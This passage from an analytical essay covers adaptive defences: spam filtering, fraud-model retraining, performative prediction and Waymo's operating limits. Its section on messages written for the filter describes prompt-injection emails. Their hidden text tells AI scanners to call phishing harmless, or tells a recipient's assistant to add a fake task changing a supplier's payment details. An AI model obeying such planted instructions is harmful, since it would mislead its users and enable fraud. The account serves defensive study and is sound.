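The most serious difficulty is a disguise the designer did not anticipate. Suppose spammers discover a trick that takes 20 points off any message's score for a flat cost of 1. They can spend the remaining 9 on ordinary edits worth 4.5 points, so a filter that blocks above 45 now passes spam that started at 69.5. To restore the old cutoff, the designer would have to block everything above 25.5, including any honest mail that scores that high. Widening the range of plausible costs would not have helped, because the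 designer's list of moves did not include the trick. Dalvi and colleagues expected that adversarial classifiers "will always require regular human intervention", and wanted future versions of their game to let designers add new features in each round.

The case for run-time reasoning is strongest here. A model that works out what a sender wants the reader to do might recognize a familiar fraud in a disguise that no one had listed. But if its weights are fixed, it is still a rule that maps messages to decisions, and opponents can probe it for weak spots with test messages, as they would any other filter. The benefit depends on whether reasoning raises the cost of disguise. If it raised the spammer's cost from 2 to 5 per point, spammers would shift their scores by at most two points. The designer could then raise the threshold from 45 to 48, and honest senders who score between 45 and 48 would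 no longer have to edit their messages.

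## Email spam filtering since the 1990s

For nearly 30 years, spam filters have faced opponents who profit from beating them, so the history of spam filtering shows how far a narrow service can get without reasoning about each case. In *Spam!* (1998), Cranor and LaMacchia weighed technical countermeasures and new laws when spam made up about 10% of email. By the time Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman published *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (2007), spam made up as much as 80% of email, although only a small fraction of it reached users. The three wrote from inside the field, as Heckerman had helped start Microsoft's work on learned filters around 1997 and Cormack ran public tests of spam filters.

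### From keywords to word probabilities

Early filters looked for words that their programmers associated with spam. Some legitimate mail mentions Viagra, though, and spammers soon learned to write "V1agra" (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003). In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending about six months on such rules. The word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate messages. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

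Bayesian filters replaced the programmer's guesses with counts. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, traced the first papers on them to a 1998 conference, where Mehran Sahami and colleagues, including Heckerman, presented one. Graham's own version started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. If a word occurs b times in the spam and g times in the legitimate mail, and the two collections are the same size, the filter estimates the probability that a message containing the word is spam as

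p = b / (b + 2g),

with a minimum of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.99. Doubling g makes the filter less likely to block legitimate mail. A word that occurs 200 times in spam and ten times in legitimate mail gets 200/220, or about 0.91. An unfamiliar word gets 0.4.

When a message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)].

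In Graham's mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. If a message contained no other evidence, the first product would be 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603 and the second 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. The message would therefore have a 0.9603/0.9606 = 99.97% chance of being spam, well above the 90% at which the filter blocks. (The formula treats the two words as independent evidence. They probably aren't, so the true figure would be lower.)

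Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000 and blocked nothing legitimate. This was one person's mail, and even a clean result on 4,000 legitimate messages would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,300. Still, the method was simple and it spread quickly. Apple and MSN soon had statistical filters and AOL was reportedly testing one, according to Graham, in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*

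### Padding, broken words and pictures

A spammer can lower a message's score by adding innocent words. Words like "perl" and "python" had a spam probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail. Adding one such word to the two-word message above lowers its score to 97%, adding two lowers it to 25%, and adding three lowers it to 0.3%. Most real spam was harder to disguise this way because it contained 15 or more words at 0.99. Graham also wanted each user to have a separate filter, trained on that user's mail, so that spammers wouldn't know which words to add.

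Graham expected good filters to force spammers into bland messages with little more than a greeting and a link. Since at best 15 in a million recipients responded to spam, a duller sales pitch might put many spammers out of business. But many of the disguises that Goodman and colleagues describe changed only the text the filter processed, so recipients still saw the original sales pitch.

Some spammers replaced ordinary letters with numeric codes that email programs would display as normal text. This trick appeared in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003. Legitimate senders rarely use such codes, so their presence was a sign of spam, and by 2004 spammers had stopped using them. Another trick, breaking up words with invisible formatting, had many more variants, and its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

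Spammers also put their text into pictures, because software that reads text in images was too slow to run on mail servers. Many providers blocked pictures that loaded from the web, so spammers embedded them in the message. When providers began recognizing copies of the same picture, spammers made each copy slightly different.

Filter developers responded mainly by retraining faster. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. By 2007, more than 100,000 volunteers were each labelling a message for Hotmail every day, and Microsoft could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. It needed this speed because filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old, and spammers sometimes adapted to a new technique within a week of its release.

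In Cormack's tests of old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. Goodman and colleagues could not tell whether spam was getting harder to detect or spammers were rotating through the same tricks. If spammers mostly rotate through old tricks, regularly retrained heuristics should be enough, because in Hubinger's model search adds little when only a few kinds of attack circulate at once.

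### Judging the sender

Spammers can easily reword a message, but have more trouble hiding the network address it came from. Providers therefore share blacklists of addresses that send spam. In 2007 most blacklists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the block took effect. Others rented hijacked home computers, which at least one supplier offered for $3 a month each.

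Email allowed anyone to put a false sender's address on a message. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending domain adds a cryptographic signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key that the domain publishes. Microsoft's Sender ID, released in 2004, also checked whether a message came from its stated domain, and covered almost 40% of legitimate email within about three years. At first spammers used it more than honest senders did, because they could register new domains and authenticate those. Authentication shows which domain sent a message, so a dishonest domain can still pass. But it lets providers build up a reputation for each domain, and spammers can't easily use a bank's good reputation by forging its address.

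Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscription from marketing messages, and keep the rate of spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules, and filters can enforce all of them without interpreting the content of messages.

### Gmail's new text encoder

Neural networks have made filters better at handling disguised words. Google (2023) replaced the encoder in Gmail's spam classifier, the part that turns text into numbers, with one called RETVec. A conventional encoder may treat "V1agra" as an unknown word. RETVec works from individual characters, and Google trained it on deliberately altered text so that variants of a word would get similar numbers.

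According to Google, the change raised the spam detection rate by 38%, cut false positives by 19.4%, and reduced the model's use of Google's machine-learning chips by 83%. A detection rate already above about 72% cannot rise by 38%, so the first figure must describe either the text classifier without Gmail's other defences or a narrower measure, such as the share of previously missed spam that it now catches. RETVec has only about 200,000 parameters, and with it Gmail got better results against spammers while using less computation per message, the opposite of what premise 4 would predict.

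Before this, Google engineers Taylor and Fingal (2007) had called spam fighting "a success story of real-world machine learning" in *The War Against Spam*. They took the fact that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders as a sign that Google's filters were precise. But five years earlier, Graham had explained that the better a filter gets, the less its users look at what it blocks, so they are less likely to notice its mistakes.

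### An old trick in 2026

In early 2026, Microsoft researchers (2026) were searching email for hidden instructions to AI assistants, written in characters that most screens don't display. On 9 February, matching messages jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million, and later peaked at 2.37 million. But the messages they sampled contained no instructions. The senders had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding", much as spammers targeting Hotmail had done in 2003.

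The senders used about 150 finance-themed domains and a reputable marketing platform, which made reputation checks more likely to treat their mail as ordinary advertising. Even so, Microsoft reports that parts of its filter that did not depend on the invisible characters flagged over 99% of the messages. These parts included reputation checks on senders and links, authentication, and machine-learning classifiers. The filter can also take a picture of a message and read the text in it, an approach that was too slow for mail servers in 2007.

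The invisible characters helped defenders identify the messages, because hardly any legitimate mail contains them. The main exception was the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which triggered false matches in the first version of Microsoft's search. After 15 May, the senders largely stopped using the characters but kept sending mail.

### Machine-written spam

Language models let spammers vary the wording of each message, which weakens filters that look for repeated text. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to measure how much spam is machine-written. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 language models were writing 51% of spam. The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier and asks a company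 for a payment. The researchers used software that detects machine-written text, and checked it for false alarms on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. The sample included only mail that Barracuda had identified as malicious, so it omits machine-written messages that got past its filters.

The machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes than messages written by people, but were no more urgent in tone. Some were rewordings of one another, apparently to test which versions got through. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails, not changing their strategies. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, another of the researchers, thought AI spam was nothing to worry about as long as it remained text.

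Personalized phishing is more worrying. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. The researchers searched the web for personal information using each participant's email address, then had a language model write a message based on what they found. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. Generic messages did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details, not better prose.

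*PiMRef* (2025) found that machine-written messages tailored to their victims got past nearly all the commercial and academic detectors it tested. Its remedy was to check each message against a store of known facts about senders. A message sent in a bank's name is suspicious if it comes from a domain the bank doesn't use, however well written it is. The method requires some processing at run time, but the decisive step is a lookup.

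### Language models as filters

A filter could also use a language model to classify each message. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three general-purpose models on emails in several languages.

| Model | Phishing caught, English | False alarms, English | False alarms, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
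| Grok-3 | 100% | 24.1% | 44.1% |

A test with nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones would produce exactly these percentages, as would a larger test in the same proportions. With only nine phishing emails, the difference between 88.9% and 100% would be one email. A filter that let everything through would be right 95% of the time on this mixture, so the paper's headline accuracy of 95% would be unimpressive if it came from similar data.

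At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose more than one a day. This rate is twice that of Graham's one-word rule about "click", although the two were measured on different mail. Newer models may well do much better, but filters need a very low false-alarm rate because most users would rather see some spam than lose a real message.

A language model is therefore easier to justify as a second opinion on doubtful messages than as the first filter for all mail. If simpler checks settled 99% of legitimate messages and a model with a false-alarm rate of 2.4% judged the rest, the model would block about one in 4,200 of all legitimate messages. This estimate is optimistic, since the doubtful messages would probably be harder to classify than average. The security company Sublime uses a language model alongside conventional signals such as suspicious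 links and first-time senders. Its AI agent, the Autonomous Security Analyst, examines messages and explains its verdicts in writing.

### Messages written for the filter

Attackers have also started writing text to manipulate these models. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 email that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained hidden text telling any language model that read it to classify the message as harmless.

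Bertiger and Wescott, who work at Sublime, report that such open instructions make up less than 1% of the attempts to manipulate AI that they see in email. Attackers more often add innocuous hidden text. One phishing message contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter, and another contained a passage from a romance novel. The same kind of padding worked against filters based on word probabilities, and attackers now use it against models that may not distinguish hidden text from text the recipient can see. Cisco Talos, a security research group, observed a rise in hidden padding between March 2024 and July 2025. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such messages since April 2026 in one retail-themed campaign.

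Sublime caught both of its example attacks, and Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but this is weak evidence that such attacks fail, because a company mostly learns about the attacks it catches. In laboratory tests, *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* found success rates of 10% to 40% for attacks that included rewording, planted instructions and switching languages. Barracuda recommends that filters analyse the text that users see. This is another improvement in features, and would help a language model as much as it would have helped a Bayesian filter.

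But it would not protect every model that reads the mail. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes emails with hidden instructions for the recipient's own assistant. One contained instructions for any AI that summarized it to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Such an email could do harm even if the recipient never opened it.

### Fraud without volume

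Bulk spammers earn so little per message that they have to send millions, and sending millions leaves patterns in the wording, links and addresses. Providers could exploit those patterns with better features, frequent retraining and changes to the mail system. Premise 4 has therefore mostly been wrong for bulk spam. The inputs were adversarial and kept changing, and errors mattered enough for providers to invest heavily in filtering, but for two decades they invested mainly in methods that don't reason about what a message means.

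Business email compromise gives operators a better reason to pay for run-time reasoning. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) cites FBI figures of 24,768 complaints in 2025 and losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. A company could afford a lot of computation to prevent one such loss. Proofpoint, which sells email security, argues that filters should now assess the purpose of a message instead of whether it looks unusual.

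Its main example shows how difficult that can be. Someone contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company, each time from a different account and with a differently worded question about a different property. Once an agent replied, the sender asked for a video meeting. One invitation arrived 13 minutes after the first enquiry, with a link that went through a genuine Google address to an unrelated site.

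A model reasoning about the first message would have found nothing wrong with it, because real buyers ask the same questions. It might have flagged the invitation, but software that simply followed the link would also have found the unrelated site. The clearest sign of fraud was that 30 supposed buyers wanted a video meeting with agents at the same company, which a filter examining one conversation at a time could not have detected.

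## Retraining: adaptation outside the deployed model

Microsoft kept Hotmail's spam filter current by training new filters and swapping them in, while the deployed filter itself did not learn. This approach is the strongest alternative to premise 4. The deployed model stays a fixed set of heuristics, and the organization around it adapts through a retraining pipeline, meaning the people and software that collect new data, update the model, test it and replace the old version. Payment fraud is a severe test of this approach because thieves keep changing their methods, mistakes cost money, and the model may have only a tenth of a second to produce a decision.

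### From a disputed payment to a new model

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system based on one that a payment company uses every day. The card terminal checks things like the PIN and the balance, hand-written rules block the most obvious frauds, and the remaining payments go through. A trained classifier then compares each payment with the cardholder's earlier purchases and sends the most suspicious to investigators, who phone the cardholders. At Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, the model acts earlier and can block a payment.

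The pipeline starts with monitoring. Operators can see within hours that payments have become larger or that the model is blocking more of them. To see whether the model is making more mistakes, they need labels, which record whether each payment was fraudulent. Investigators supply a few labels the same day. Others come from chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the merchant. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the company assumes it was legitimate.

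Retraining then needs a trigger, such as a nightly schedule or a fall in accuracy. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* treats the decision as a trade-off between the costs of retraining and of lost accuracy. If monthly fraud losses rise by £10,000 for each month of the model's age, and retraining costs £20,000, then retraining every R months costs an average of 20,000/R + 5,000R pounds a month, which is lowest at R = 2. If automation cuts the cost of retraining to £200, the best interval falls to six days.

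The training itself can be quick. Stripe's *How we built it* (2023) reports that a new design cut training time by more than 85%, to under two hours. Developers then test the new version against the current one. According to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, Stripe compares how many payments each version would block, overall and for each merchant, because a model that is better on average could still start blocking payments from a small shop's customers.

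A cautious operator releases the new version in stages, perhaps starting with 1% of payments, and keeps the old version ready for a rollback. If a company handles a million payments a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, a 1% stage covers 10,000 payments and about ten frauds a day. The operator could spot a jump in blocked payments within hours, but ten frauds a day are far too few to show a small change in missed fraud.

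### What freezing the model preserves

Between releases, the model that handles payments is the one developers tested. Developers can compare two versions on identical payments, rerun a decision a customer complains about, and return to an earlier version. Fraudsters can probe the model for weak spots, but they can't change its weights during an attack. Drexler wanted services to have these properties, and a model that learns as it runs would lose at least some of them.

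However, a frozen model could still contain a learned optimizer, and each retraining is another chance to learn the wrong objective. Like Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, two fraud models trained in the same way could agree on all of last month's payments but disagree about next month's.

A release can also introduce a new error, as Waymo's August 2025 update did with school buses. Rolling back is a less reliable fix here than in ordinary software, because fraudsters may have already learned to beat the old version.

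### Late labels and the exposure sum

Let L be the number of days between the start of a fraud scheme and the release of a model that catches it, and let T be the number of days the scheme lasts. If the fraud is spread evenly over those days and the old model misses all of it, then

unprotected share = L/T, up to a maximum of 1.

With a retraining lag of 30 days, a 60-day fraud scheme runs unopposed for its first 30 days, and a 20-day scheme ends before the new model is deployed. Fraudsters choose how long a scheme lasts, so they can respond to slow retraining by working in short bursts.

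Most of L is time spent waiting for labels. Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, explained in a talk on evaluating fraud models that a cardholder may take a week or two months to notice a fraudulent payment. If labels take 30 days, monthly retraining adds 15 days on average and daily retraining adds half a day. Switching from monthly to daily retraining therefore reduces the unprotected share of a 60-day scheme from 75% to 51%, but it doesn't help with a 20-day scheme, which ends before its first labels arrive.

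Investigators can shorten the wait. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) reports that manual reviews usually produce a decision within minutes or hours. If that reduces L to one day, the system is unprotected for only 5% of a 20-day scheme. But investigators mostly see what the system already finds suspicious. Dal Pozzolo's team assumed investigators could check 100 cards a day, while the larger of the team's two datasets averaged roughly 180,000 payments a day.

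Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to use these scarce early labels on more than 75 million payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the complete labels that arrived a week later, then averaged their scores. This identified fraudulent cards more precisely than a single classifier trained on all the labels, because the late labels were so numerous that they outweighed the early ones. The team also created abrupt changes by joining payments from months that were not consecutive. Precision fell by 7.7% for the combined system, compared with 12.5% for a classifier that used only late labels.

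In a test of how the delay affects performance, a hypothetical classifier that received every correct label immediately outperformed the one whose complete labels were a week old. Real delays can be much longer.

A deployed model that learns from outcomes at run time still has to wait for chargebacks to arrive, just as retraining does. A model that can recognize a new scheme from the payment itself, without having seen how similar payments turned out, can respond sooner. People can also reduce the delay by writing a new blocking rule as soon as they understand a scheme, much as a moderator might edit a written policy.

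### Payments that never reveal an outcome

When a model blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes how this can undermine retraining. In the example, developers train a model on payments from January to September, validate it on October's payments, and deploy it at the end of December, after allowing 60 days for disputes. The model works well, but when they repeat the procedure a year later with the same features and algorithm, the new model is much worse.

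The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the second had few examples of the kinds of fraud that the first was good at catching. Manapat thought fraudsters had also adapted, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

The remedy is to let some suspicious payments through on purpose. In Manapat's made-up example, 100,000 payments out of a million score above the blocking limit. The company allows 5,000 of these, chosen at random, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each allowed payment represents 20 that scored above the limit, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were probably fraudulent. If another 10,000 frauds scored below the limit, normal blocking would have caught about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. When developers retrain the model, they count each of the 5,000 payments 20 times.

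In this example, the company gets its information by letting through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped. Manapat recommended letting through more payments just above the limit, where the model is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores.

The investigators' labels have a related bias, since they come from the payments that looked most suspicious. Dal Pozzolo's team tried a standard correction, which gives more weight to under-represented kinds of payment. The correction made the alerts less precise because it reduced the influence of the payments that most resembled fraud.

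### Testing a detector forward in time

Developers can easily overestimate how long a frozen model will last. *TESSERACT* (2018) identified two biases in tests of Android malware detectors. Researchers mixed apps from different dates, so a detector could train on malware newer than some of the apps it was tested on. They also tested detectors on an unrealistic proportion of malware.

The second bias can be very large in payment fraud. Suppose a detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. If half the payments in the test are fraudulent, 99% of its alerts will be correct, but that falls to 15% if only 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, as in Dal Pozzolo's data.

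*TESSERACT* trains a detector on older apps and tests it on successive later periods to show how its performance decays. Its results for particular detectors are now dated, but the method still applies. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

A more recent figure comes from Stripe, where retraining the same model on newer data raises recall, the share of fraud it catches, by up to half a percentage point per month, according to ByteByteGo's summary of the company's engineering reports. This average could reflect slow decay, but it could also hide a total failure, because a new scheme that made up 0.5% of fraud and escaped completely would lower recall by the same half point.

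### When repeated retraining settles down

Even with immediate and complete labels, retraining might never finish, because each new model changes what fraudsters do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when the process settles. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of cases that results from deploying it. Each round of retraining picks the model that would have done best on the data its predecessor produced:

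θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimizes the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ_t).

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. The theorem depends on three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
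- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which means the least it curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values.

After one round of retraining, two different models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, so the gap shrinks with each round and retraining converges on a single stable model.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its estimate in pounds of the average fraudulent payment. Fraudsters respond to a higher estimate by stealing smaller amounts, so the actual average is 100 − εθ, and retraining sets θ to that average. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1. If ε is 0.5 and θ starts at 0, it goes to 100, 50, 75 and 62.5, and eventually settles at about 66.7. If ε is 1, the same starting point makes it alternate between 0 and 100 forever. If ε is 1.5, the stable value is 40, but a model that starts at 41 goes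 to 38.5, 42.25 and 36.6, with each swing 1.5 times as large as the last.

At or above the threshold, retraining may or may not converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could alter three of the ten features a bank used, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. Only the lowest sensitivity they tried, 0.01, met the theorem's condition.

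An operator could raise γ by penalizing large parameters, which makes the model respond less to each new batch of data. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that this can remove the useful stable models too. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, finding a stable model is computationally hard once sensitivity is even slightly above the threshold, so a better retraining procedure would not solve the problem in general.

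The theorem fits payment fraud only loosely. It assumes that deploying the same model twice would produce the same data, which is untrue if fraudsters invent a new scheme between deployments. It also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. Even a stable model may let through a great deal of fraud.

Blocking also means that a tiny change in the model can have a large effect on the data, because payments above a cutoff fail and the rest succeed. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give an example in which the model predicts a single value θ, and every case is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. Retraining on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1, and no single model is stable. If the operator instead switches at random between two models, one just above ½ and one just below, the combined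 data are half ones and half zeros. The best single value for those data is ½, so retraining on them would change almost nothing.

Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of this kind is stable however people respond to the models, provided the models come from an online learning method whose average regret tends to zero. For squared error, retraining on all the data so far, instead of just the latest batch, is enough. This is poorly suited to payment fraud, where the newest data are the most valuable.

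### Stripe's models in 2025 and 2026

Stripe's fraud product, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds. Stripe reported in 2023 that Radar wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. If both figures describe the same payments, Radar would wrongly block about 1,000 payments in every million, roughly the same as the number of fraudulent ones.

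In 2025, Stripe announced a "foundation model" trained on tens of billions of transactions, which it planned to use across its payment products. The first results concerned card testing, in which criminals try many stolen cards to see which still work. The new model raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* gives the detection rates as 59% before and 97% after, so the share of missed attacks fell from 41% to 3%.

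This improvement came from more data and a larger model, which is the last of the four alternatives to run-time reasoning. Stripe says the model captures hundreds of subtle signals about each payment, which sounds like a very large store of heuristics.

By May 2026, Radar covered all the payment methods Stripe supported, including bank debits and cryptocurrency. Large businesses could also have a model customized with their own data, such as customers' loyalty status. Bakouch reports in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that these customized models caught at least 15% more fraud for early users without blocking more honest payments.

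Some of Radar's adaptation needs no retraining. When Stripe blocks a stolen card, it flags the device and internet address for every other business on its network. This changes one of the model's inputs but not its weights. Flagging can therefore make L very short for a thief who reuses a device, even if the chargebacks take two months, but it doesn't help against a thief who changes everything at once.

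Radar also analyses the websites of new merchants "the way a human fraud analyst would", looking for signs such as luxury goods at implausible prices. Bakouch doesn't explain how this works, but it is the part of the product that most resembles reasoning about a case. The analysis can also be slower, since a platform can take much longer to approve a merchant than a payment.

### Is the pipeline itself an adaptive system?

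Forrester's *Stripe Sessions 2026* (2026) describes Stripe as moving from rules toward "adaptive, model-driven fraud detection". If retraining runs every day without human involvement, the model and its pipeline together respond to fraudsters much as a single learning system would. Fraudsters may also be able to influence what it learns. Undisputed payments count as legitimate, so someone could use their own cards to make hundreds of strange purchases at a fake shop they run, dispute none, and so train the next model to treat such purchases as safe.

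Drexler replies that a system does not have to modify itself to gain new capabilities. Development has separate stages, and people can guide and monitor it from outside the technical loop. Keeping these stages separate makes the process easier to inspect and control.

The reply is convincing about objectives. Programmers write down the loss that retraining minimizes, whereas nobody specifies the objective of a learned optimizer. The loss can still be bad. For example, a pipeline that minimizes chargebacks might learn to refuse customers who check their statements carefully. But an engineer who suspects this can examine the loss and the training data, and remove the fake shop's strange purchases from that data.

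The reply is harder to defend when retraining is frequent. Suppose 1% of new versions have a serious fault that the tests miss. Monthly releases would produce a faulty version about once in eight years, and daily releases three or four times a year. But each faulty daily version runs for only a day, so if the next version is sound, customers face a faulty model 1% of the time on either schedule.

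Faster releases are no worse in themselves if the tests stay as good, but they weaken one test, which is checking how earlier versions performed in use. If a fraud model is released daily and chargebacks take 30 days to arrive, about 30 newer versions will have gone out before anyone knows how much fraud the first one missed. Engineers can still inspect every part of the pipeline, but they have to approve each version without knowing how the previous month's versions performed.

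## Restricting the inputs a service accepts

Besides retraining a model to suit its inputs, an operator can restrict the inputs to those the model already handles, by limiting where and when the service runs, accepting only a fixed format, or passing difficult cases to a person. Each method requires a way to tell whether a case is within the limits. This is easy when a map or a form defines the limits, and much harder when the service itself has to detect inputs it can't handle.

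### Operational design domains

J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines the vocabulary of automated driving. It defines an operational design domain as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, which can include places, weather, times of day and the presence or absence of certain road features. At level 4 on the standard's scale, a car drives without anyone ready to take over, but only inside its domain. A level 5 car would have no such limits.

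Some limits are easier to enforce than others. A car can check on a map whether a street is in its service area, but to enforce a rule against driving on flooded roads, the operator has to find out which roads are flooded, preferably before a car reaches them.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which gives Waymo's account, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The water swept it into a creek. The fault was in how the car responded after detecting the water, so a better flood detector would not have prevented the accident. Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars with the same fault.

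As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and in places where flooding was more likely, without changing the driving model. Every car had the new limits the same day. The software update for school buses had taken eight weeks from the first known case, so restriction can be a much faster repair than retraining.

The limits worked for a month, until 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour and another empty car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo was using those alerts to decide where to run. It then stopped all service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused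 San Antonio. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) adds that a handful of other cars in the city were held up.

Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, and the company was working on more software updates in late May. On 18 November, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. This time a car did stop, in front of water spouting from a manhole, and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. The recall concerned faster roads, so a car stopping on a city street does not prove that Waymo had fixed the fault. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a passenger whose car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay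 Area* (2026) reports that the company paused its Bay Area service five days later, before the next storm arrived.

In May, Waymo stopped using freeways because its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the permanent remedy, new software that recognizes these zones better and slows down when it detects one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. In November, California temporarily barred the cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The restriction in May had given engineers about five weeks to improve the driving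 software, but once it ended, safety on freeways still depended on that software.

### Fixed formats

A strict format makes the boundary exact. The machine-readable part of a standard passport has two lines of 44 characters, and each character must be a capital letter, a digit or a filler symbol. Some fields also carry a check digit. To calculate it, software multiplies the field's digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3, 1 and so on, adds the results and keeps the last digit of the total. For a birth date of 27 July 1952, written 520727, the total is

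5×7 + 2×3 + 0×1 + 7×7 + 2×3 + 7×1 = 103,

so the check digit is 3. If a scanner misreads any one digit of the date, the check fails and an officer can look at the passport. The scanner doesn't need a learned sense of what a strange passport looks like, because programmers wrote down what a valid one looks like.

Restricting the format of inputs also limits what an adversary can do. A spammer can't put an invisible character in a field that accepts only digits. But a correctly completed form can still contain lies, just as an authenticated email can.

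### Abstention and its arithmetic

To see how much abstention can gain, suppose that 98% of a service's cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 2% are hard, with an error rate of 10%. The overall error rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.298%.

The hard cases cause about two-thirds of the errors. If the service sends every hard case to people, its error rate on the rest is 0.1%, and people need to review only one case in 50.

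This works as long as the share of hard cases stays near 2%. Suppose the service receives 1,000 cases an hour and has enough staff to handle 30 hard ones, comfortably more than the usual 20. If 20% of cases suddenly become hard, staff receive 200 an hour and the queue grows by 170 an hour. After three hours, 510 cases are waiting, and a new hard case will wait 17 hours for an answer. Even if the share then returns to 2%, staff shorten the queue by only ten cases an hour and need 51 hours to clear it.

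The operator could let the model decide every input until the surge ends. Its overall error rate would then be 2.08%, about seven times the rate before abstention was introduced. To hire enough people for the surge, the operator would have to employ almost seven times as many as usual, and most of them would be idle on ordinary days.

This problem doesn't show up in averages. If the surge lasts three hours and happens once a year, the share of hard inputs over the whole year is still almost exactly 2%.

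### The San Francisco blackout

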